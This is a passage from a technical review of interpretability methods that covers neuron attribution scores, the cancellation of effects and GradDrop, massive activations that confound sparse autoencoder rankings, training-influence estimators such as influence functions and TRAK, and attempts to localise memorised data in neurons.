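h1[13] was chosen partly because its activation and contribution were poorly correlated, so it may not be typical. But cancellation was also common across the rest of its layer. The measure of cancellation was the total size of a neuron's positive and negative contributions divided by the size of its net contribution. Separating full routes to the output made this ratio about three times as large as separating only the neuron's connections to the next layer. Networks trained from three different random starting points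 gave similar results.

The number of routes grows exponentially with depth. In a 12-layer network with about $10^{28}$ routes, Liu and colleagues' search algorithm found the 100,000 strongest in 11 minutes on a laptop. But even for GPT-2 small, storing the derivatives between the neurons of just two layers would take 2.5 terabytes.

When a neuron's effects partly cancel, a small error in estimating one of them can also cause a large relative error in the score. Suppose a neuron has a direct effect of 10 on the output and an indirect effect of −9 through a later layer, for a total of 1. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 11%, the neuron's score is almost zero.

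The second correction in AtP*, called GradDrop, is meant to catch such neurons:

1. Block the gradient through the output of one layer and recompute all the scores.
2. Repeat this for each of the model's $L$ layers.
3. Add up the absolute values of each neuron's scores and divide by $L - 1$.

The divisor is $L - 1$ because a neuron's score is always zero when its own layer is blocked. In the example, blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect leaves a score of 10. If the model has 36 layers and no other layer is involved, the final score is 10/35, or about 0.29, which is still too low but no longer zero.

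Kramár and colleagues tested GradDrop in Pythia-12B on a prompt that asks for Barcelona's country, with Beijing as the comparison. It greatly improved the ranks of the most important neurons that the plain method had missed. For the three largest of these, the direct effect was 5.35, 12.2 and 0 times the total effect. The first two figures are consistent with cancellation between direct and indirect effects. The third neuron had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes.

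GradDrop needs up to one extra backward pass per layer. Kramár and colleagues recommend it for a single pair of prompts. They recommend the plain method for neuron scores averaged over many prompts, because a neuron's effects rarely cancel on all of them.

### Very large activations

A neuron can rank highly just because its activation is always large. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 100 on every sample and a weight of 0.1 for output A, while another has an activation that varies between 0 and 2 and a weight of 3 for the same output. The first always scores 10, and the second never scores more than 6. Each score is exactly how much output A would drop if that neuron were set to zero, but the first neuron contributes nothing to the differences in output between samples. If the second neuron's activation averages 1 and the scores use each activation's difference from its average, the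 first neuron always scores 0 and the second scores up to 3.

Massive activations are extreme cases of this in language models. They are a few entries of the residual stream that take enormous values at a few token positions, and they help create attention sinks, which are tokens that attract attention regardless of their meaning. Delisle and Tan (2026) studied how they affect rankings of sparse autoencoder features in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. In the middle layers of ten language models, a single direction accounted for 70–99.9% of the variance in the activations.

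Delisle and Tan trained several autoencoders on each model's activations, changing only the random seed, and checked how many of the 50 most important features in one autoencoder had a close match in another. The table also includes their results from removing the dominant direction before training.

| | GPT-2 | Pythia-1.4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 47% | 63% | 66% | 58% |
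| Top 50 by activation × gradient | 13% | 6% | 17% | 46% |
| Top 50 by integrated gradients | 7% | 10% | 11% | 34% |
| Top 50 by effect of removal | 6% | 6% | 40% | 87% |
| Top 50 by activation × gradient, dominant direction removed | 84% | 90% | 93% | 63% |

In GPT-2, Pythia and Llama, the features that ranked as most important were less likely than the average feature to recur across runs with different random seeds. An autoencoder can build the dominant direction from many different sets of features, and each run finds a different set. Each feature in a set points partly along the dominant direction, and the parts that point elsewhere cancel when the features are added together. These features make up only about 1% of the total. Removing one does real damage, mostly because the other parts no longer cancel, so it ranks as highly important even though its presence depends on the random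 seed.

In Gemma-2-2B, where the dominant direction accounts for less of the variance, ranking by removal was reliable, but ranking by either gradient method was not. This suggests that the scores themselves have a weakness, not just the removal test.

Another repair needs no retraining. It excludes features that point even slightly along the dominant direction, then ranks the rest by the effect of removing them. This raised the match rate among the top 50 to 77.5–96% in the nine models tested with several seeds, but the ranking leaves out a signal that the model uses.

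A model's own neurons can't have the same instability, because retraining an autoencoder doesn't change them. Rankings of these neurons can still include some that score highly on a large share of prompts, such as the 17 always-on neurons that Shilov and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B and left out of their groups.

### Can one method handle every case?

The toy examples show how the methods' scores differ. In these examples, integrated gradients moves all the neurons together from zero. The last column uses RelP's rules and extends its output-to-input ratio to the minimum function.

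| Target | Activations | Neuron | Removal effect | Plain score | Integrated gradients | RelP rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\min(h, 1)$ | 2 | $h$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $3 - h$ | 0 | $h$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $\min(h_1 + h_2, 1)$ | 1, 1 | $h_1$ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $a + b - ab$ | 1, 2 | $a$ | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Integrated gradients and RelP fix saturation and reveal the redundant neuron, but miss neuron $a$, which the plain score gets exactly right.

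Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove a more general limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their theorems cover attribution methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP, which is based on Shapley values. Linear means roughly that the scores for a sum of functions are the sums of their scores. For any reasonably rich class of models, including neural networks, such scores can be no better than random guessing for inferring how a model behaves, such as whether the output would rise or fall after a small change to a feature.

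With a single neuron, completeness means that the neuron's score must equal the target's total change from the baseline. For example, $f = h/2$ and $g = \min(2h, 3 - h)$ are both 0 at the baseline $h = 0$ and 1 at $h = 2$, so any complete method gives the neuron a score of 1 for both. But at $h = 2$, raising $h$ slightly increases $f$ and decreases $g$. The gradient-times-activation scores, 1 and −2, differ in sign accordingly, although −2 is a bad estimate of what removing the neuron does to $g$.

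The theorems are narrower than Sarpong and Commey's summary that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. They don't generally cover the plain score, which is complete only in special cases such as ReLU networks without biases. They also describe the worst case over a class of models, so a score could still predict the effects of ablations well in a particular trained network.

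They also don't prevent anyone from learning about a model by running it. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then evaluating the model repeatedly to answer it. Depending on the question, this could mean removing a neuron, changing its activation slightly, or removing a group of neurons.

Testing every neuron is often impractical, so Kramár and colleagues use scores to decide which ones to test first. They then replace the activations of random subsets of the remaining neurons and compare the average effect of subsets with and without each neuron. This gives a statistical upper limit on the effect of any neuron that the scores missed. The method assumes that the effects of neurons roughly add up, so strong redundancy between neurons could make the limit unreliable.

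## Does a training sample's score show how much the model learned from it?

A neuron's score on a training sample describes how the trained network processes that sample, not how much the model learned from it. Every neuron would have the same score on two identical photos with the same label, even if only one of them had been in the training set.

The word "influence" can be confusing here because it has two meanings. Leino and colleagues use it for a neuron's effect on an output in a network with fixed weights. In research on training data, it usually means training influence, which is how the model's behavior would change if a sample were left out of training or given a different weight.

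### Rescaling weights and training them

Both kinds of influence depend on the same gradients. Let $\delta_k$ be the derivative of the target with respect to $a_k$, the weighted sum that enters unit $k$ of the next layer. If the target is the loss, $\delta_k$ is the unit's error. Since $a_k$ contains the term $w_{jk}h_j$, the gradient for the weight from neuron $j$ to unit $k$ is

$$\frac{\partial T}{\partial w_{jk}} = h_j\,\delta_k$$

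A neuron's score is the sum, over its outgoing weights, of each weight times its gradient. After training, the average gradient of each weight is zero, so signed loss scores also average to zero. Increasing all of the neuron's outgoing weights by 1% changes the target by about 1% of the score. If the network applies the same weights at many positions, this holds for the sum of the neuron's scores over those positions.

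Training changes the weights in a different way. A step of gradient descent subtracts the gradient, multiplied by a learning rate $\eta$, from each weight. For the outgoing weights of neuron $j$, this lowers the sample's loss by about

$$\eta\sum_k \Big(\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{jk}}\Big)^2 = \eta\,h_j^2\sum_k\delta_k^2$$

A neuron's score on a sample depends on whether its current weights line up with the errors, but how much the sample changes those weights does not. A sample can therefore change a neuron's weights a lot even when the neuron's score on it is zero.

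This happens in the example network when the sample is labeled B and the network predicts A. The errors for A, B and C are about 0.73, −0.73 and 0.

| | Activation | Loss score | Gradients for the weights to A and B | Share of the fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 2 | 2.92 | 1.46, −1.46 | 19% |
| Neuron 2 | 1 | −2.19 | 0.73, −0.73 | 5% |
| Neuron 3 | 4 | 0 | 2.92, −2.92 | 76% |

Neuron 3 scores zero because its weights to A and B are equal, but those weights change the most because it is the most active neuron. With a learning rate of 0.1, its weight to A falls from 0.5 to 0.21 and its weight to B rises from 0.5 to 0.79. The neuron had no effect on the choice between A and B before the step, but now it makes B more likely to be chosen.

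### What a second sample adds

Training influence usually concerns a second sample, because the aim is to find out how learning from one sample changes the model's behaviour on another. Let $h'$ and $\delta'$ be the activations and errors on a test sample. After a small gradient step on the training sample, the test loss falls by about $\eta$ times the dot product of the two samples' gradients. For one layer, this dot product splits into two factors:

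$$\sum_{j,k} (h_j\delta_k)(h'_j\delta'_k) = (\delta\cdot\delta')\,(h\cdot h')$$

The first factor compares the errors on the two samples, and the second compares their activations. If either is zero, the step has no first-order effect on the test sample through this layer.

Suppose a layer has two neurons that feed a single output with weights (5, 5) and no bias. On a training sample the activations are (2, 0), so the output is 10 and neuron 1 has a score of 10. On a test sample the activations are (0, 3), so the output is 15. The dot product of the two activation vectors is 2 × 0 + 0 × 3 = 0. A gradient step on the training sample changes only the weight of neuron 1, which is inactive on the test sample, so the test output stays at 15.

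If the activations on the test sample were (1, 3) instead, the second factor would be 2 and the training sample could have an influence. But if the correct output for the training sample is 10, its error is zero and a training step on it changes nothing. The score of neuron 1 is 10 in all of these cases.

The zero applies only to this layer's weights. Updating a bias would change the output for every sample, which adds $\delta\cdot\delta'$ to the dot product. Weights in earlier layers could also change and alter the activations on the test sample.

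### Influence functions, TracIn and TRAK

A single step also leaves out how the rest of the training data responds. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang brought from robust statistics to neural networks in 2017, take this into account. They estimate how the trained weights would shift if one sample counted slightly more in the training loss, and what this shift would do to the loss on a test sample:

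$$I = -\nabla L(\text{test})^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(\text{train})$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Its inverse shrinks changes that would hurt the fit to other samples.

This can create influence where the gradient dot product is zero. In the example with weights (5, 5), let the loss be half the squared error. Suppose that over the training set, the squares of the two activations each average 2 and their product averages 1. Then

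$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1\\ 1 & 2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad h^{\top}H^{-1}h' = -2$$

The two neurons are often active together in the other samples. If the weight of neuron 1 rises to fit the training sample, the weight of neuron 2 has to fall to keep the other outputs about right. The output for the test sample does depend on neuron 2, so it changes too.

The Hessian is far too large to compute for a modern network. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned 129.9 million parameters in their language-model experiments, so the full Hessian would have about 17 quadrillion entries. Practical methods approximate it. EK-FAC, for example, treats each layer separately.

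TracIn (2020) needs no Hessian. It sums gradient dot products over several training checkpoints, weighted by the learning rate, so its score can reflect what the model learned from a sample early in training. TRAK (2023) compresses each sample's gradient with a random projection and corrects for similarities between training samples. It uses gradients of the log-odds, but multiplies each document's score by $1-p$, where $p$ is the average probability of the document's tokens, to convert back to the ordinary loss.

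### Testing the methods on known training documents

In October 2026, Yu and colleagues published a benchmark for such methods, built from the invented facts they had taught to a language model. Each fact appears in up to 50 differently worded documents. Given a question about a fact, a method has to rank the documents that state that fact above all the others.

The usual versions did badly when several documents stated the same fact. On invented functions, TRAK found about 90% of the right documents when there was one per fact, but less than 10% when there were 50. EK-FAC fell from 70% to 45%, and the other gradient methods, including TracIn, stayed below 35%. TRAK fell to almost zero when the data also included documents that copied the questions' format but were about other functions. BM25, a standard search formula that only matches words, did well throughout because the invented names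 are distinctive. Comparing the model's final-layer activations on the question and each document worked badly in every setting.

Yu and colleagues attribute the failure to dilution, because only a few tokens in a document state the fact and their contribution is averaged with that of all the others. The ordinary loss makes this worse because its gradients are tiny on confident predictions, whereas the gradient of the negative log-odds with respect to the logits always has a length between 1 and $\sqrt{2}$. In a document about a rule for sorting objects, the ordinary loss gave the highest scores to the names of the objects, while the log-odds gave higher scores to the words that state where the objects go. The document moved from rank 1,499 to rank 12 out of 1,500.

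For the six methods that allowed the comparison, using the log-odds and counting only the highest-scoring tokens raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points.

A small loss gradient on a familiar document means that one more training step on it would change the model little. The gradient doesn't measure how much the model learned from that document earlier, and finding the source of a fact requires knowing that.

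Retraining tests training influence more directly. On a separate set of factual questions, Yu and colleagues removed the documents that each method ranked highest, retrained the model and measured the drop in accuracy. With the largest number of documents removed, switching to the log-odds increased the drop from 8% to 40% for TRAK. Switching to the log-odds and counting only the top tokens increased it from 7% to 23% for the plain gradient dot product and from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC. Counting only the top tokens made little difference here, so how much it helps depends on how widely a document's evidence is spread.

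### A score with training influence as its target

A gradient-times-activation score can use any differentiable number as its target, including training influence. Yu, Ghosal and Gan (2026), in *Correcting Influence*, used this to find which features of a training sample are responsible for its influence on a test question. Their features come from a sparse autoencoder inserted into a middle layer of a language model. Apart from the sign, the score for feature $j$ is

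$$r_j\,\frac{\partial}{\partial r_j}\Big[\nabla L(\text{test})^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla L(\text{train})\Big]$$

Here $r_j$ is the feature's activation on the training sample, and the gradients inside the brackets are with respect to the weights after the autoencoder. In the example with weights (5, 5), both neurons score zero when $H$ is left out, because neuron 1 is inactive on the test sample and neuron 2 is inactive on the training sample.

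Since the target already contains a gradient, the score requires a second derivative. Computing it separately for each feature would take as many passes as there are features. Yu, Ghosal and Gan first combine the test gradient with the inverse Hessian into a fixed vector. This vector's dot product with the training gradient is a single number, so one more backward pass gives the derivatives for all the features. This was 10 to 20 times faster.

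They tested the method on two models with 1 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions. For each question, they kept the training samples with the most similar gradients, averaged each feature's score over these samples and removed the highest-scoring features. Removing 50 to 100 features greatly lowered the logit of the correct answer and often changed the model's choice. Removing features chosen by activation size, by frequency or at random had less effect. Keeping only the highest-scoring features also preserved more of the correct answers.

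These ablations were done in a fixed model, so they show that the features matter for answering the question, but not that the model learned to use them from the highly ranked training samples. Showing that would require retraining without those samples. Yu, Ghosal and Gan warn against reading their scores as the exact effect of leaving a sample out of training. They also compared their ranking only with simple baselines, not with the plain score for the answer's logit, which is the natural comparison in an ablation test.

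### Gradient norms and the value of a sample

Some methods give each training sample a single score without looking at individual neurons or at a second sample. In *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (2021), Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite proposed two such scores for choosing which samples to drop from a training set. GraNd is the length of the gradient of the sample's loss with respect to all the weights, averaged over several randomly initialized networks. EL2N is the length of the vector of predicted probabilities minus the one-hot label.

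For a single layer, the length of a sample's gradient is the length of the error vector times the length of the activation vector. The square of the gradient's length is the dot product of the gradient with itself, so GraNd measures how strongly a training step on the sample would reduce that sample's own loss.

In 2023, Kirsch tried to replicate the results. EL2N worked as reported when computed early in training, but GraNd at initialization was no better than dropping samples at random, contrary to the original finding. Its score correlated strongly with the length of the input's vector of pixel values. This makes sense for the first layer, whose gradient is the error times the input. GraNd became useful later in training. Kirsch also found that the 2021 software had a bug in restoring saved networks.

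Even an accurate gradient norm doesn't show whether a sample helps the model. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) trained image classifiers after giving 10% of the training images a random wrong label. The gradient from these images was about as large as the gradient from all the others together. For most of the time the network was learning the wrong labels, the two gradients pointed in nearly opposite directions (cosine similarity below −0.75). The mislabelled samples therefore had a large influence, but it mostly worked against the correctly labelled ones.

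Gradient size also fails to pick out text that a language model has memorised. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, split the effect of a training update on a sequence's loss into three factors:

$$\Delta L = -\,\lVert\Phi\rVert\;\lVert u\rVert\;\cos(\Phi, u)$$

$\Phi$ is the gradient of the sequence's loss, averaged along the update, and $u$ is the part of the update that comes from a given training sample. The factors of their dot product are how sensitive the sequence's loss is to changes in the weights ($\|\Phi\|$), how large the sample's part of the update is ($\|u\|$), and how well the directions of $\Phi$ and $u$ align.

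They simulated updates at saved checkpoints of the Pythia language models. A sequence counted as memorised if the finished model could continue its first 32 tokens with the exact next 32. For Pythia-1B, the memorised sequences differed from the others mainly in how well they aligned with the updates they themselves caused:

| Type of sequence | Alignment with its own update |
|---|---|
| Memorised, more than five copies in the training data | 0.3–0.4 |
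| Memorised, at most five copies | About 0.25 |
| Not memorised | About 0.18 |

The alignment is below 1 because the optimizer rescales each weight's gradient according to that weight's recent gradients. The memorised sequences with many copies had the smallest updates on average, so ranking sequences by update size would put them last. Updates from other training data also tended to undo what the model had learned from these sequences, which may be why memorising them took so many repetitions. This hardly affected memorised sequences with few copies.

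### Can a memorised sample be traced to a few neurons?

If the model stored each memorised sample in its own small set of neurons, scores on that sample might at least show where it was stored. Maini and colleagues looked for such neurons in ResNet-9, a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. For each of 1,000 mislabelled and 1,000 correctly labelled training images, they used gradients to find the channel that mattered most for that image and least for the others. They set that channel to zero and repeated the process until the prediction changed.

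This took 5.1 channels on average for a mislabelled image and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. Removing the channels for a mislabelled image also lowered the network's accuracy on the rest of the training set by less. The channels were spread over many layers. When the researchers reset a single layer and retrained it on correctly labelled images only, the network usually still gave the wrong labels it had memorised, so most individual layers were not needed to retain those labels.

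The small number of channels suggests that memorisation is concentrated, but it could also mean that the memorised label scores only slightly higher than the next-highest label. In that case, removing a few neurons will change the prediction even if hundreds contributed to it.

A stricter test requires knowing which neurons store the memorised text. In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) chose 1% of a language model's MLP neurons at random and trained only their output weights until the model had memorised a new sentence. They repeated this for 156 sentences and tested how well each method found the trained neurons. The table shows how many of those neurons were in the top 1% of each method's ranking.

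| Method | GPT-2 (124M) | Pythia-2.8B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 49.5% | 34.3% | 36.8% |
| Slimming | 48.1% | 37.0% | 39.9% |
| Effect of removing each neuron | 24.9% | 10.6% | Not tested |
| Integrated gradients | 20.5% | 11.6% | 12.8% |
| Activation × size of output weights | 3.0% | 7.8% | 7.9% |
| Random | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Hard Concrete and Slimming come from network pruning and learn which neurons to keep. The third row measures exactly how much the loss on the sentence changes when a neuron is removed, which a gradient-times-activation score only estimates. This measurement found only about a tenth of the trained neurons in Pythia-2.8B, so even a perfect estimate would have missed most of them. One likely reason is that the model also writes the sentence using many neurons that weren't trained on it, and removing one of these can raise the loss as much as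 removing a trained neuron.

Chang and colleagues also studied sequences that models had memorised in ordinary training. Removing the 0.5% of neurons that Hard Concrete ranked highest made Pythia-6.9B forget an average of 57.7% of the tokens in the target sequence. But every method had trouble erasing one sequence without damaging the model's memory of others.

Eichin and colleagues found an even smaller set of parameters by adding up each parameter's estimated contribution to learning the memorised sequences. Setting about two in every 100,000 parameters to zero stopped Pythia-1B from reproducing them, with little effect on its loss on other text. In models of up to one billion parameters, intervening on a single attention head was enough. The same intervention works for many unrelated sequences at once, so the head is probably part of a shared mechanism for recalling text rather than the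 place where the model stores any one of them.

Other experiments suggest that memories are spread out. *Reason to Rote* (2025) studied language models that had memorised wrong answers to reasoning problems. Removing two important attention heads badly damaged the models' reasoning but affected the memorised answers less. The paper concludes that these answers depend on signals from many tokens and intermediate results, so some signals remain when others are lost.

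The evidence from diffusion models, which generate images, is mixed. *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (2026) selects a small number of heads that contain 61% of the neurons that an earlier method, NeMo, linked to memorised prompts (77% in the first four layers). But *Finding DoRI* (2025) shows that different inputs can produce the same memorised image through very different activations, in every type of layer. Two methods can therefore agree on the neurons behind one prompt and still miss other activations that produce the same image.

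Researchers can also force a network to store what it memorizes in chosen neurons. Maini and colleagues reserved a few neurons for each training sample and switched them on only when training on that sample. Removing all the reserved neurons afterwards reduced accuracy on the mislabelled CIFAR-10 images from 99.3% to 3.1%, while accuracy on the correctly labelled ones fell from 99.9% to 90.8%. Many of the correctly labelled images that the network misclassified after the removal were ambiguous or unusual. Accuracy on new images rose from 79.3% to 82.7%.

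A similar approach worked less well in language models. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) describes an experiment in which repeated text could update only one set of MLP neurons, and all other text could update only another set. Even with all its neurons in place, the model performed worse than a normally trained one. As training went on, removing the neurons reserved for repeated text increasingly hurt the model's predictions on new text, so those neurons had come to hold more than memorised sequences.
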